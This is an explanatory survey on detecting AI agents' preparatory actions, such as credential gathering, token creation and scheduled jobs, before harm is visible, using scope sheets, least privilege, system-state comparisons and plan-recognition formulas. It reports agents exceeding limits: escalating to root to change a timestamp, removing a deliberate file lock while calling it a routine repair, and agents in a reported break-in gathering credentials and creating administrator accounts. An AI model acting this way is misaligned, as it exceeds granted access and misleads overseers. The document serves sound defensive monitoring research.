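# Recognizing preparatory actions by AI agents before their goal is visible

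## What preparatory actions are and why one action rarely reveals its purpose

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or a code repository. The model is usually a large language model, and *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes an agent as a large language model with tools, credentials and an objective. Agents are a security concern because their credentials let them read files, spend money and start other programs in someone's name. A run is one complete attempt at a task, including all its recorded actions.

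Preparatory actions make an agent's later work possible or easier but do little for the agent by themselves. Examples include fetching a password, gaining access to a folder and opening an account. Most long tasks need a few preparatory actions, but a data theft needs them too, and may need the same ones. A monitor, meaning a person, program or model that reads an agent's run and decides whether to flag it, therefore has to judge these actions before anyone can see what they lead to.

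The overt step is the first action in a run that is plainly harmful or forbidden when seen alone. The prefix is the part of the run that the monitor has observed so far, ending before any overt step. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a collection of 1,000 test runs, represents a run as a sequence of steps X = (x₁, …, x_T), with k† as the position of the first explicitly unethical step. A reviewer who works after the fact reads all of X, while a monitor that has to give warning reads only x₁ to x_k, for some k smaller than k†.

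Finding k† takes judgment. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes an agent that drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, then collects passwords and logs in. It commits to mailing out the stolen data only at message 67. The benchmark marks the first commitment to anything harmful separately from the first commitment to the final goal. Message 25 is the one that matters for early warning, because the passwords are stolen well before message 67. One could argue that the draft at message 14 already made the harmful intent clear enough.

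### Resources, permissions and surroundings

Preparatory actions by agents fall roughly into acquiring resources, changing permissions and setting up an environment. These categories overlap (a new access token is both a resource and a permission), but they help in interpreting an agent's run.

Resources are mostly credentials, money and computing power. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a safety filter for the company's coding agent, includes a typical case in which an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching the machine for other tokens that might work, without asking anyone. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) uses simulated office tasks with similar temptations. In one, a cloud service is about to slow down for lack of budget, and the agent can move credits from another team without the finance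 department's approval. In another, the agent can meet a deadline by submitting a computing job under a more privileged account than its own.

An AI agent can acquire a resource properly and still receive more access than its task allows. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an agent may spend twenty dollars on one isolated, read-only machine. The price, payment and receipt are all correct, but the provider returns an administrator credential that reaches outside networks. A refund might not help, because it can restore the money without destroying the credential.

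When an agent changes permissions, it changes what the system will let it do, though it may gain no new object. For example, it might edit its own permission settings, override a maintenance control so that a software release can continue, or alter the rule that would shut its machine down to save costs.

Setting up an environment covers accounts, storage, scheduled jobs and communication channels. A scheduled job is a program that the computer starts automatically at set times, so it keeps working after the agent has finished. Notes can also have an effect after the agent has finished. In one of the simulated office tasks, the agent is supposed to pass information to the next shift through an approved queue, but the shortcut is to leave hidden notes for its own later sessions.

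The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists unauthorized resource acquisition as one of seven warning indicators. This includes gaining access to restricted interfaces, obtaining higher permissions and recruiting human helpers. The indicator depends mainly on whether these actions are authorized, since the list would otherwise cover much of a system administrator's routine work.

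### One run with two endings

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its sales reports to a new database. The agent lists the credentials stored on its machine, creates a token with write access to the backup storage, installs a scheduled job and copies a table to new storage. Each action has an obvious use in both an honest migration and a theft.

| Action | Use in a migration | Use in a theft |
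|---|---|---|
| Lists stored credentials | Finds the login for the old database | Finds out which systems are within reach |
| Creates a token with write access to backup storage | Saves a backup before changing anything | Gains a place to collect data |
| Installs a scheduled job | Carries over each day's new reports until the switch | Gains a way to send data later |
| Copies a table to new storage | Tries the transfer on a small batch | Gathers the data for sending |

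In the harmless continuation, the agent loads the remaining reports, checks that no rows are missing, removes the job and cancels the token. In the harmful one, the scheduled job sends the table to an address outside the company. That transfer is the overt step, and the four actions before it are the prefix. A monitor that had only the prefix could not tell the two runs apart.

Real pairs of runs would seldom match so exactly. The table might hold customers' bank details and no sales figures, or the token might grant far more access than a backup needs. Close matches are still possible, as *PreAct-Bench* shows by pairing honest and dishonest runs of the same task. In its university admissions example, the agent publishes criteria, revises the weights in a scoring sheet and discusses how applicants fit with faculty members, and the three steps together prepare a covert selection of favored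 candidates. A language model that rated steps in isolation found those of the dishonest runs about as innocent as those of the honest ones. When it rated how closely each step served the hidden aim, the dishonest runs scored up to 79%, roughly double the honest ones. The model needed to know the aim to detect the connection. *PreAct-Bench* had used a model instructed to write steps that look harmless alone, and had then edited out telltale wording. The scores therefore confirm that such runs can exist, but not how often a real agent's preparations would look this harmless.

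### Why different goals call for the same means

Theorists worked out a general explanation for the overlap in the table well before today's AI agents existed. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007; published in conference proceedings in 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. The stock example is a chess robot, which needs computing power to run its algorithms and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors (*Rational agents have universal drives*, 2013). Omohundro (2009) said in *AGI-08 Talk* that more space, time, energy and matter help with almost all goals.

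*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that some intermediate goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom called this the instrumental convergence thesis. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns because trouble with the authorities would get in the way of nearly everything else they care about, but people wouldn't normally call that a drive. An AI agent may likewise fetch a password only because it helps with some other goal.

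Both arguments reason from goals to means, but a monitor has to infer the goal from the means it observes. Convergence makes this harder because different goals lead to the same actions. For example, if 80% of honest migrations and 90% of thefts involved listing stored credentials (invented figures), the likelihood ratio would be 0.9 ÷ 0.8, so the observation would be about 1.1 times as probable under theft. An observer who had put the chance of theft at one in a thousand should then raise it to about 1.1 in a thousand, which hardly justifies an alarm. Plan recognition, the branch of AI that infers goals from incomplete sequences of actions, needs observations that distinguish better between the candidate goals.

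Philosophers disagree about how much convergence predicts even in the forward direction. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) models an agent that faces a tree of choices and chance events and always takes the branch with the highest expected utility. To represent an observer's ignorance of the agent's goals, Tarsney draws its utility function at random, without favoring any outcome in advance, and asks whether the agent would more likely than not seek power. He concludes, with qualifications, that it would. But many options cannot be ranked by power without knowing something about the agent's final goals. For example, whether write access to backups or read access to the payroll gives an agent more power depends on what the agent is trying to do. On Tarsney's account, convergence predicts better for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and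 an agent migrating a database is far from that position.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to a different step. Agents won't necessarily pursue a means just because it would help with many goals, since they have several goals at once and will not sacrifice all the others to one. Money would serve many of Thorstad's purposes, for example, but Thorstad still would not rob a bank, out of regard for other people, fairness and the law. The objection is aimed at arguments about catastrophe, but it is also useful to monitors. If most agents that could use more access ask for it properly, then one that takes it against the rules has revealed that a restraint is missing or overridden, but not what the access is for.

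The experiments in *Instrumental Choices* fit this reading. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran ten models from early 2026 through seven tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 attempts (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those. Blocking the official route raised the number of shortcuts taken from 4 in 210 attempts to 37 in 210. When the rules permitted the shortcut, agents used it 7.6 percentage points less often if it no longer helped with the task than if it did. A review of the 86 cases found that the shortcut served the assigned task in 83, and that the agent had tried the official route first in 74 of those 83.

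An evaluator who inferred a secret agenda from the disappearance of another team's credits would have been wrong nearly every time. This was partly due to the design, since nobody had given these agents a secret agenda and the tasks were short. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a break-in that year by the company's own agents, some of which had stopped working on their own tasks and were gathering access and credentials that might be useful to the group.

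An action can matter even when its purpose is unclear. A token with write access to the backups lets the agent do more, whatever the agent created it for. An honest agent can overwrite a backup by mistake. Someone else can also hijack the agent through prompt injection, by planting instructions in a file or web page that it reads. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* points out that a broad grant leaves permissions the agent doesn't need open to this attack. Zhu and Wang therefore propose a safeguard that doesn't require inferring the agent's motives: every newly acquired resource stays in quarantine until the provider's records have been checked to establish what it can actually do.

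### Goal, harm and permission

Three questions about a preparatory action are easy to confuse: what the agent's goal is, whether the run will end in harm, and whether the action was allowed.

Knowing an agent's goal would not be enough to know the outcome. An agent with a good goal may delete a shared resource that it mistook for its own test copy, and an agent with a bad goal may try to get data out and fail. A monitor sees only the actions taken so far, so it has to infer both the goal behind them and the outcome that will follow. By contrast, whether an action was allowed depends on the action and the rules in force when the agent took it, both of which already exist.

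Anthropic's filter for Claude Code blocks a dangerous action whichever of four reasons is behind it: the agent is overeager to help, it has made an honest mistake, a prompt injection has hijacked it, or it is pursuing a goal of its own. The filter is now the default on several of the company's plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, and checks whether the user's request authorizes the action, since an action can relate to the user's goal without being authorized.

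In the database example, the company asked for sales reports in a new database and never mentioned backup storage, so the token goes beyond the request, even if a backup would be prudent. Anthropic's default rules also cover searching through credential stores and installing scheduled jobs. Whether they cover copying the table depends on whether the company has listed the new storage as trusted. A monitor can decide all of this before the fifth action, and its verdict is the same for the migration and the theft. The drawback is that the honest agent is stopped too, at least until it finds another way or the user gives permission.

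Whether an agent had permission can sometimes be checked against plain facts. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues detected shortcuts with programs that inspected the state of the simulated system, such as whose credits had moved, and a later review of the records changed the total only from 84 to 86. Judging permission takes more interpretation with real users. In Anthropic's tests, the filter blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents and let through 17% of a small sample of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as permission for the action. A request to "clean up" some proposed code changes, for instance, does not permit an agent to overwrite their history.

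A breach of permission also doesn't prove bad intent. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026), which presents a monitor for agents on long tasks, recommends using the monitor's labels to support human decisions and warns against reading them as evidence of malice.

The reverse error is to assume that permitted actions are safe. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model whose steps could each look acceptable while the sequence led to an outcome that nobody would have approved. OpenAI now has a monitor review whole runs. If the sales company had approved the credential search, the backup token, the scheduled job and the new storage in advance, every action in the prefix would have been allowed in both versions of the run. A reviewer could then have distinguished the theft from the migration before the data left only by judging the goal or the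 likely outcome.

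## Deciding before the run what the task requires

The verdicts on the database migration depended on what the company had asked for, and a request to move some sales reports leaves many details unspecified. By default, Anthropic's filter strictly treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. An evaluator who knows the task in advance can be more precise by listing what the task allows in a scope sheet before the agent starts.

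### Writing the scope sheet

Most preparatory actions involve systems, credentials, spending, network destinations, lasting changes or contact with people. Under each heading, the evaluator writes down what the agent may use, whether it may change it or only read it, and when the permission ends. A sheet for the migration could look like this:

| Heading | What the task allows |
|---|---|
| Systems | Reading sales reports in the old database; writing to the new database and its storage |
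| Credentials | Using the two logins that the company supplies; seeing the names of other stored credentials, but not opening them; creating none |
| Spending | Nothing beyond the new database's monthly budget |
| Network destinations | The two database servers and the new storage |
| Lasting changes | The new tables; scheduled jobs that copy between the two databases and end at the switch |
| People | Questions to the employee who set the task |

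Broad entries such as "may send email" are of little use. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes the tools an agent can see, the tool it needs at the current step, the details of the call (such as the recipient, file path or amount), the data that comes back, and the access that a helper agent inherits. Such an entry covers only the tools the agent can see and leaves out the recipient, which usually determines whether an email is harmless.

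*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) is a good model for the sheet. It has 30 security-testing tasks, each with a scope statement for the agent and a more exact rubric for the graders. The rubric lists forbidden systems, identities and operations, along with any exceptions, and links each prohibition to the sentence that told the agent about it, so that graders don't fault an agent for a rule it never saw. In one task, an agent tests whether an ordinary helpdesk account can read a restricted ticket. The agent may try to open the ticket, because that is the test the client wants, but it may not reassign the ticket to its own account.

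Caldwell and colleagues built every task so that the agent could reach the goal only by exceeding its scope. Eight models stayed within scope in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs. These figures are close to worst-case, since real tasks usually have a permitted route too. Checking whether the agent had obtained the secret missed 331 violations that a model found by reading the whole runs, though the model also flagged some innocent runs.

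The agent should normally see the scope as well. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on harmless jobs, such as tidying a folder, in two versions that differed only in a paragraph stating what the agent could touch. Depending on the model, agents took out-of-scope actions in 0% to 3.9% of runs with the paragraph and 15.8% to 21.1% of runs without it. The effect was much smaller in a larger and more varied set of tasks, falling from 17.1 to 2.6 percentage points for one model. To test how an agent infers limits by itself, an evaluator needs runs without the paragraph, because runs with stated limits mostly test whether the agent follows instructions.

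### Least privilege

A scope sheet applies least privilege, an old principle of computer security that a person or program should have only the access the job needs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) extends the principle to agents by tying access to the current task, adjusting that access as the task changes, and requiring explicit authorization for anything more.

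Agents often start with far more access than the task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* gives the example of a coding assistant summarizing the open issues in one code repository. Two read-only tools would be enough, but a common type of access token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach. Narrow access also makes monitoring easier, because an assistant with only the two read-only tools would have to request or take any further access, and either would be noticeable. With the broad token, it could make extensive preparations without changing any permissions.

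Software can draft part of the sheet from the task description. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, trained a small language model to predict which of 15 permissions an office task needs, using 500 labeled tasks from an invented company, and tested it on another 100. Limits based on the employee's department removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted access that an agent with every permission would have had, and adding the model's predictions raised this to 84.4%. But 21% of the test tasks lost at least one permission they needed, above the 10% ceiling Noyan had set before the experiment, and the 84.4% includes these wrongly removed permissions. A person should therefore review such a draft before anyone enforces it.

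### Baselines from ordinary runs

A sheet written from the task description alone will miss routine steps that nobody thinks to mention, such as creating temporary files. To find them, the evaluator collects earlier runs of the same task by the same agent, with the same model version and tools, and counts how often each kind of access or change occurs. These counts serve as a baseline for judging whether a new run is unusual.

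A small baseline can miss fairly common actions. If an action occurs in a share p of ordinary runs, the chance of seeing it in none of n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 30 runs, that chance is still 5% when p is about 9.5%, so an action that never appeared may still occur in nearly one ordinary run in ten. Ruling out actions more common than 1% at the same 5% level takes about 300 runs.

An action's frequency doesn't show that the task needs it, either. An agent may list all stored credentials in every run without needing them. *SkillScope* (2026), a tool for limiting the permissions of add-on instructions for agents, tests necessity more directly by replaying the task with the action removed or disabled and comparing the results. If the task still succeeds, the action was unnecessary, at least in that run.

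Frequency also doesn't show that an action is allowed. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut 100 real coding sessions off partway and had a model play the user and the computer from there. In one scenario, the agent had to edit a file that turned out to be read-only. The three models tested got around the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions, so a baseline built from these sessions would have classed the bypass as normal. When the project instructions forbade the bypass, two of the models never did this, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 sessions. The evaluator should therefore remove any actions that break the rules from the baseline before using it.

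Baselines taken from people can mislead in the opposite direction. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* reports seven days of data from June 2026 on coding agents that set off the security company's Windows rules, which its engineers had written to catch human attackers. Counted by machines affected, 56.2% of the blocked activity was classed as credential access and 28.8% as running suspicious commands. Many of the credential alerts came from programs decrypting passwords and other login data stored in a browser, which one popular add-on does to automate browsing. In another case, an agent tried to download a programming language from its official website and switched methods when the security software blocked its first attempt. Sophos notes that such switching used to distinguish a live attacker from a simple script.

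Sophos sells the product whose rules fired and presents the alerts as evidence that the product works as designed, though it calls the data a short first look. The percentages cover only the alerts, so they don't measure how often agents trigger a rule, and Sophos did not establish what every agent was trying to do. Still, the examples are enough to show that alarms calibrated on people need to be recalibrated for agents. Sophos wants to adjust some rules and keep others, since decrypting stored passwords is risky whether a person or an agent does it.

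### Comparing the system before and after a step

An action log lists the commands and tool calls an agent issued, but not all of their effects. To find those effects, a program outside the agent's control can record the system's accounts, access tokens, scheduled jobs, files and permissions before and after a step and list the differences. The evaluator then matches each difference to a logged action and to the scope sheet. For a new token, this includes checking what the token can reach and when it expires. A new account that matches no logged action needs an explanation even if the log looks harmless.

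Qu and colleagues express the test for an out-of-scope action, op, as a formula:

op ∉ A and (ΔΣ_write ≠ ∅ or ΔΣ_read ∩ R_sensitive ≠ ∅)

Here A is the set of actions that the request authorizes, explicitly or implicitly. The first condition in brackets holds if the action changed anything on the system, and the second if it read something from a list of sensitive places, such as a folder of login keys. The second is necessary because reading a password doesn't change the system, so a comparison of system states would miss it. The monitor therefore needs the log as well.

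The log itself may be incomplete. Qu and colleagues found that recording commands in the shell, the program that runs text commands, missed the agents' built-in tools for reading, searching and editing files. They added the agents' own event records and took a digital fingerprint of every file before and after each run. Early warning would require a comparison after at least every step that could change a file. A comparison at the end of the run comes too late and misses any file that the agent created and then deleted.

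A serious change can also look like maintenance in a log. In one of Lim and Neo's sessions, an agent recognized that someone had locked a file deliberately, but it removed the lock anyway and described this as a routine repair. It continued for about sixty more messages without restoring the lock. Comparing the file's permissions before and after the change would have revealed the missing lock, however the agent described it.

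*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) audits every action before it runs and again afterward, based on its observed effects. Training a small model against these audits reduced the rate of events in which it used excess authority from 4.56% to 0.79%.

Without a regular comparison, unauthorized accounts can go unnoticed for days, as happened at OpenAI in 2026. According to its August technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, agents created administrator accounts on an internal server for software packages on June 26. On July 5, responders found an unauthorized account, unauthorized storage areas, and added programs that could run commands, but only because the server had broken down. A daily comparison of the account list could have revealed the new accounts more than a week earlier.

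### Sorting the migration's actions

An evaluator can use the sheet and the state comparison to sort each action in the migration into one of three categories. An action is required if the sheet allows it and the task would fail without it. It is plausible but unneeded if the sheet allows it and it could help, but the task could succeed without it. It is outside scope if the sheet doesn't allow it, even if it would help.

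| Action | Change on the system | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lists stored credentials | None | Plausible but unneeded, since the company supplied both logins |
| Creates a token with write access to backup storage | A new credential for a system that is not on the sheet | Outside scope |
| Installs a scheduled job | A program that runs every night | Plausible but unneeded, since one last copy at the switch would do |
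| Copies a table to new storage | New files in the new database's storage | Required, if the table holds sales reports |

The monitor can't identify the thief from these verdicts, but it can use them to decide where to look next. It can ask why the agent needs the token, which only requires an honest agent to answer one question. It can also inspect where the scheduled job sends data. If the job already contains an address outside the company, the job is also out of scope, and the monitor has found the theft before any data leaves. If the agent adds the address later, the monitor will see at the next comparison that the job has changed.

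### Root access for a timestamp

An action counts as required only if the agent cannot finish without it and the sheet allows it. A case in OpenAI's technical report shows why the second condition is needed. During training, an agent had to publish a post showing an exact update time on a social media site inside its test environment. The site offered no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings, discovered that its browser ran with root privileges (full control of the machine), used them to give itself root access, and changed the time.

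Nobody would object to the agent's goal, so an observer who inferred it correctly would have found nothing wrong. But the preparation was serious, because root access would have let the agent do almost anything else on that machine. An observer with a scope sheet would have noticed the change of permissions at once. The proper outcome would have been a report that the site could not set the time.

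The agent received a positive reward, which can make similar behavior more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs for the model that carried out the break-in. More of the probing would have looked normal against a baseline built from late in that run, which is another reason to check baselines against written rules.

### Comparing the apparent task with the assigned one

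A monitor could also compare the task that an agent appears to be doing with the one the user set. InferAct, which Fang, Zhu and Gurevych (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents*, presented at the EMNLP conference, does this with language models in two steps:

1. One prompt gives the model the agent's actions and what the agent observed after each, and asks what task would explain them.
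2. Another prompt asks whether completing that inferred task would also fulfill the user's request. If not, and the agent may still be partway through, a further prompt asks whether it is on the right track.

The agent's apparent task can add details to the user's request but must not omit any. If a user asks for a vanity bench and the agent appears to be buying a grey one with metal legs, the purchase fulfills the request. If the user had asked for a grey one with metal legs, buying just any vanity bench would not be enough. In one shopping example, the user wanted blackout shades of 66 by 66 inches and the agent was about to buy custom-sized ones. InferAct detected the difference, but the other methods in the example did not.

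Fang and colleagues tested InferAct on online shopping, questions that require searching for facts, and simulated household chores. It ran only before actions they had marked as critical, such as pressing "Buy Now", giving a final answer or heating an object. They used three language models as detectors, and InferAct had the highest macro-F1 in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. Macro-F1 averages how well a detector recognizes faulty and correct runs, and a perfect score is 1. The version of InferAct that outputs probabilities scored between 0.54 and 0.83. Judging by its reliability scores, between 44% and 74% of its alarms were correct. Some false alarms came from excessive caution, as when one model's output raised the possibility that an apple needed slicing before the agent heated it.

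Even so, the alarms helped. In the shopping task, the agent's success rate rose from 30% to 47.7% after three rounds of written feedback when the simulated reviewer checked at most half of the tasks, and to 57% when it checked all of them.

These results are only partly encouraging for recognizing preparatory actions. The models date from 2023 and 2024, the user's task was always clear, and the faults were mistakes such as choosing the wrong product; no agent was pursuing a hidden goal. InferAct also waits for a critical action, so somebody has to decide in advance that creating a token counts as one. Even then, the first four actions of the database theft look like a migration with a backup, so the inferred task would probably match the assigned one, and in the timestamp case it would match exactly.

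### Tasks that nobody can scope in advance

The main objection to this approach is that people give agents open-ended work because they don't know which steps it will take. An agent asked to find out why a website is slow may discover halfway through that it needs access to a second server. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that a language model is hard to restrict in advance because it can perform many different functions, and that existing work has not solved how to write the policy. Qu and colleagues likewise limit their benchmark to tasks whose boundaries someone can list before the run.

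The usual reply is that a sheet can be incomplete if the agent must ask about anything not on it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes a small baseline of access, an outer limit set by the owner, and temporary extensions in between. The agent incurs a larger penalty as these extensions become more powerful or more frequent. Nobody has yet tested this design in practice. In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) have a language model write short-lived permissions during the run, which a fixed program checks before the agent can change anything. Their system blocked the violations they tested without rejecting harmless actions.

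There is some evidence that asking before continuing helps keep agents within scope. Qu and colleagues compared OpenHands, an agent framework that does this, with three frameworks that are more permissive. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, went out of scope in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. OpenHands also completed slightly more of its tasks, although the comparison excludes OpenHands runs that timed out.

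But asking users for permission doesn't protect them if they approve everything. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. It also had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one request contained a plainly dangerous command. They rejected it 13.6% of the time, but only about 5% once they had seen 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic filter blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its filter does better, and the testers were not protecting their own projects, but the decline in rejections over a session is hard to dismiss.

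The reply to the objection therefore holds only if questions are rare. A monitor should reserve them for unlisted actions that would create credentials, accounts, jobs or outside connections, and let the agent create a temporary file without asking. Many questions can also come before the run. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. If an agent's plan for the slow website lists the second server as something it may need, the user can decide about that access while still attentive. For an agent that works overnight, someone also has to decide what happens when nobody answers. Claude Code ends an unattended session after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in total.

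## Inferring the goal from the actions seen so far

InferAct prompts a language model to name the one task that best explains an agent's actions. An observer can also consider several possible goals and update the probability of each after every action. Plan recognition researchers have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly with people and simulated robots as the agents.

### From plan libraries to planners

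Early methods relied on plan libraries, which are handwritten collections of ways to reach each goal. Kautz and Allen formalized this approach in 1986. Their observer draws conclusions from all the library plans that fit the actions, so it doesn't commit to one explanation too early. A library for the database example would contain several ways to move a table and several ways to steal one, and the four actions in the prefix would fit plans of both kinds.

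In *Plan Recognition*, Kautz distinguishes "intended" recognition, where the observer can assume that the agent is trying to make its intentions clear, from "keyhole" recognition, where the observer can't. Monitoring an AI agent is keyhole recognition at best, because the agent might be trying to hide its intentions.

Libraries take a lot of work to write, and an agent that finds a new route to a goal matches no entry. Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, therefore replaced the library with a model of the available actions. A planner, a program that searches for the cheapest sequence of actions leading to a goal, can then work out the plans when the observer needs them. The observer supplies:

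- the initial state, such as which logins the agent has and where the data is
- the possible actions, with what each one requires, changes and costs
- the candidate goals
- the observations, which are the actions seen so far, in order and possibly with gaps

The 2009 method keeps a goal only if the observed actions fit into an optimal plan for it. In one example, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". The shortest plan for each word takes 14 moves. After the observed moves, only "tray" can still be finished in 14 moves total, so the method rejects the other two.

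This method is too strict for real agents, which don't always take the shortest route. In the database example, the company supplied both logins, so the shortest plans for the migration don't include listing the stored credentials. If the shortest plan for theft does include it, the method would rule out migration after one unnecessary command and leave theft as the only explanation.

### The cost difference

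A year later, Ramírez and Geffner replaced this yes-or-no test with a probability, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010). For each candidate goal G and the observations O, the planner finds two costs. One is c(G, O), the cost of the cheapest plan for G that contains the observed actions in order. The other is c(G, not O), the cost of the cheapest plan for G that does not. The difference between them is

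Δ = c(G, O) − c(G, not O)

If Δ is positive, an agent pursuing G could have reached it more efficiently without the observed actions, and if Δ is negative, avoiding those actions would have been less efficient.

The method then assumes that the probability of a course of action falls exponentially with its cost:

P(O|G) = a · exp(−β · c(G, O))

P(not O|G) = a · exp(−β · c(G, not O))

The constant a is the same in both lines, and β expresses how strongly the agent prefers cheap plans. Dividing the first line by the second gives exp(−βΔ). The agent either produces the observations or doesn't, so the two probabilities add up to 1, and therefore

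P(O|G) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ))

Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior probability P(G), which is how probable the goal was before the run, and divides by the total over all candidate goals H:

P(G|O) = P(O|G) · P(G) / Σ P(O|H) · P(H)

Ramírez and Geffner use an example to explain why they don't compare c(G, O) with the cost of the lowest-cost plan of any kind, which may seem simpler. An agent that can move up or sideways on a grid starts by moving up. One possible destination is straight above it, and two others are above it to the left and right. Moving up first adds no cost for any of the three, so the simpler comparison can't distinguish them. But an agent heading for the left or right destination could have moved sideways first at no extra cost, while an agent going straight up could not. Δ is therefore lowest for the destination straight above, which becomes the most probable.

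In another example, an agent wanders toward one of six cells on a larger grid. Its path does not follow a shortest route to any of them, so the 2009 method would reject all six. The 2010 method ranks three wrong cells highest at first and two wrong cells highest after step 7. The true destination stands out only after step 11.

### The formula applied to the database

Suppose every action costs 1, β = 1, and before the run the observer sees a 99% chance that the agent's goal is an honest migration and a 1% chance that it is taking data out. The plan costs below are invented.

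| Actions seen | Candidate goal | Cheapest plan with them | Cheapest plan without them | Δ | Probability of the actions given the goal | Probability of the goal afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists credentials | Migration | 11 | 10 | +1 | 0.269 | 96.5% |
| Lists credentials | Taking data out | 12 | 15 | −3 | 0.953 | 3.5% |
| Lists credentials, creates token, installs job | Migration | 13 | 10 | +3 | 0.047 | 82.5% |
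| Lists credentials, creates token, installs job | Taking data out | 12 | 18 | −6 | 0.998 | 17.5% |

Listing the credentials adds one unnecessary step to the migration, but a thief who skipped it would need three more steps to find out which systems are within reach. The action has a probability of 0.953 under theft and 0.269 under migration, a ratio of about 3.5, so it raises the probability of theft from 1% to about 3.5%. After three actions the likelihood ratio is about 21 and the probability of theft is about 17.5%, so more than four in five such runs would still be honest. If the prior were 0.1% instead of 1%, the probability after three actions would be only 2.1%.

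The table simplifies the method by using "without them" to mean without any of the observed actions. Ramírez and Geffner count a plan as "not O" if it omits even one of the actions or takes them in a different order. Under their definition, the 15-step theft that avoids listing credentials would still count as "not O" after three actions, so Δ for the theft could not fall below −3, and the final probability would be at most 16.9%.

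The correction is small because the probability of the actions under theft is already close to 1, its maximum. The likelihood ratio therefore can't exceed 1 + exp(βΔ), where Δ is the value for the migration. To raise the probability of theft from 1% to 50%, the honest agent's detour would have to be at least 4.6 steps long, however well the actions suited a thief. So an evaluator should spend most of the modeling effort on the assigned task and how agents normally do it.

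If Δ is the same for every goal, the likelihoods cancel and the prior doesn't change. Suppose the observer sees only the copying of a table, a convergent means that both a migration and a theft require. Δ is then minus infinity for both goals, the action has probability 1 under both, and the chance of theft stays at its prior of 1%.

*Investigating the Combination of Planning-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Goal Recognition* (Wilken, Cohausz and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example from home automation, in which someone in a flat drinks two beers and then goes to the bathroom. The candidate goals were preparing a meal, watching television, showering and using the toilet. After 28 actions, including all the drinking, each goal still had a probability of 25%. Using a toilet doesn't require drinking beer, so the planner did not connect them. The toilet became the most probable goal only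 at the fifth of the last six steps, when the person was standing next to it. A monitor could have the same trouble with an AI agent that gathers access long before it needs any.

### How well it works and how long it takes

Ramírez and Geffner tested their method on six sets of planning problems, including a simple model of network attacks. In the hardest set, the observer had to pick the word that an agent was spelling from a list of 20. With a tenth of the actions visible, about six words tied for most probable, and the true word was always one of them; the tie narrowed to about two words when half of the actions were visible.

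These results overstate how well the method would work for early warning. The visible actions were sampled at random from the whole plan rather than taken from its start, so even a small sample could include one of the last steps. In four of the six sets, the agent also followed an optimal plan exactly.

The planner must solve two problems for every candidate goal. With a planner that guarantees an optimal plan, the word problems took 20 to 35 minutes each on average. A faster planner with a four-minute time limit almost always gave equally good results. An observer who repeated the calculation after each of 100 actions, with 20 candidate goals, would need to solve 4,000 planning problems. Wilken and colleagues describe a later variant that plans onward from the agent's current position and requires solving about half as many problems. For finding routes on a map, *Cost-Based Goal Recognition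 in Navigational Domains* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) showed that a simpler formula gives identical results in less than half the time under all but one set of conditions.

Another shortcut in the formula affects accuracy. It considers only the best plan that contains the observed actions and the best plan that doesn't, even if many others are equally good. If a goal has four equally good plans and only one contains the observed actions, the formula gives the observations a probability of one half, although one quarter would be more accurate. Generating many plans for each goal would fix this, but it takes far longer. Another team's reimplementation of a method that samples 1,000 plans exceeded the 20-minute limit on every problem in 14 of 15 domains.

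### Counting landmarks

Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019) proposed a faster method in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*. It uses landmarks, which are actions or conditions that every plan for a goal must include. A program extracts the landmarks for each candidate goal once. After that, the observer only has to check what share of them the agent has reached, without running a planner again.

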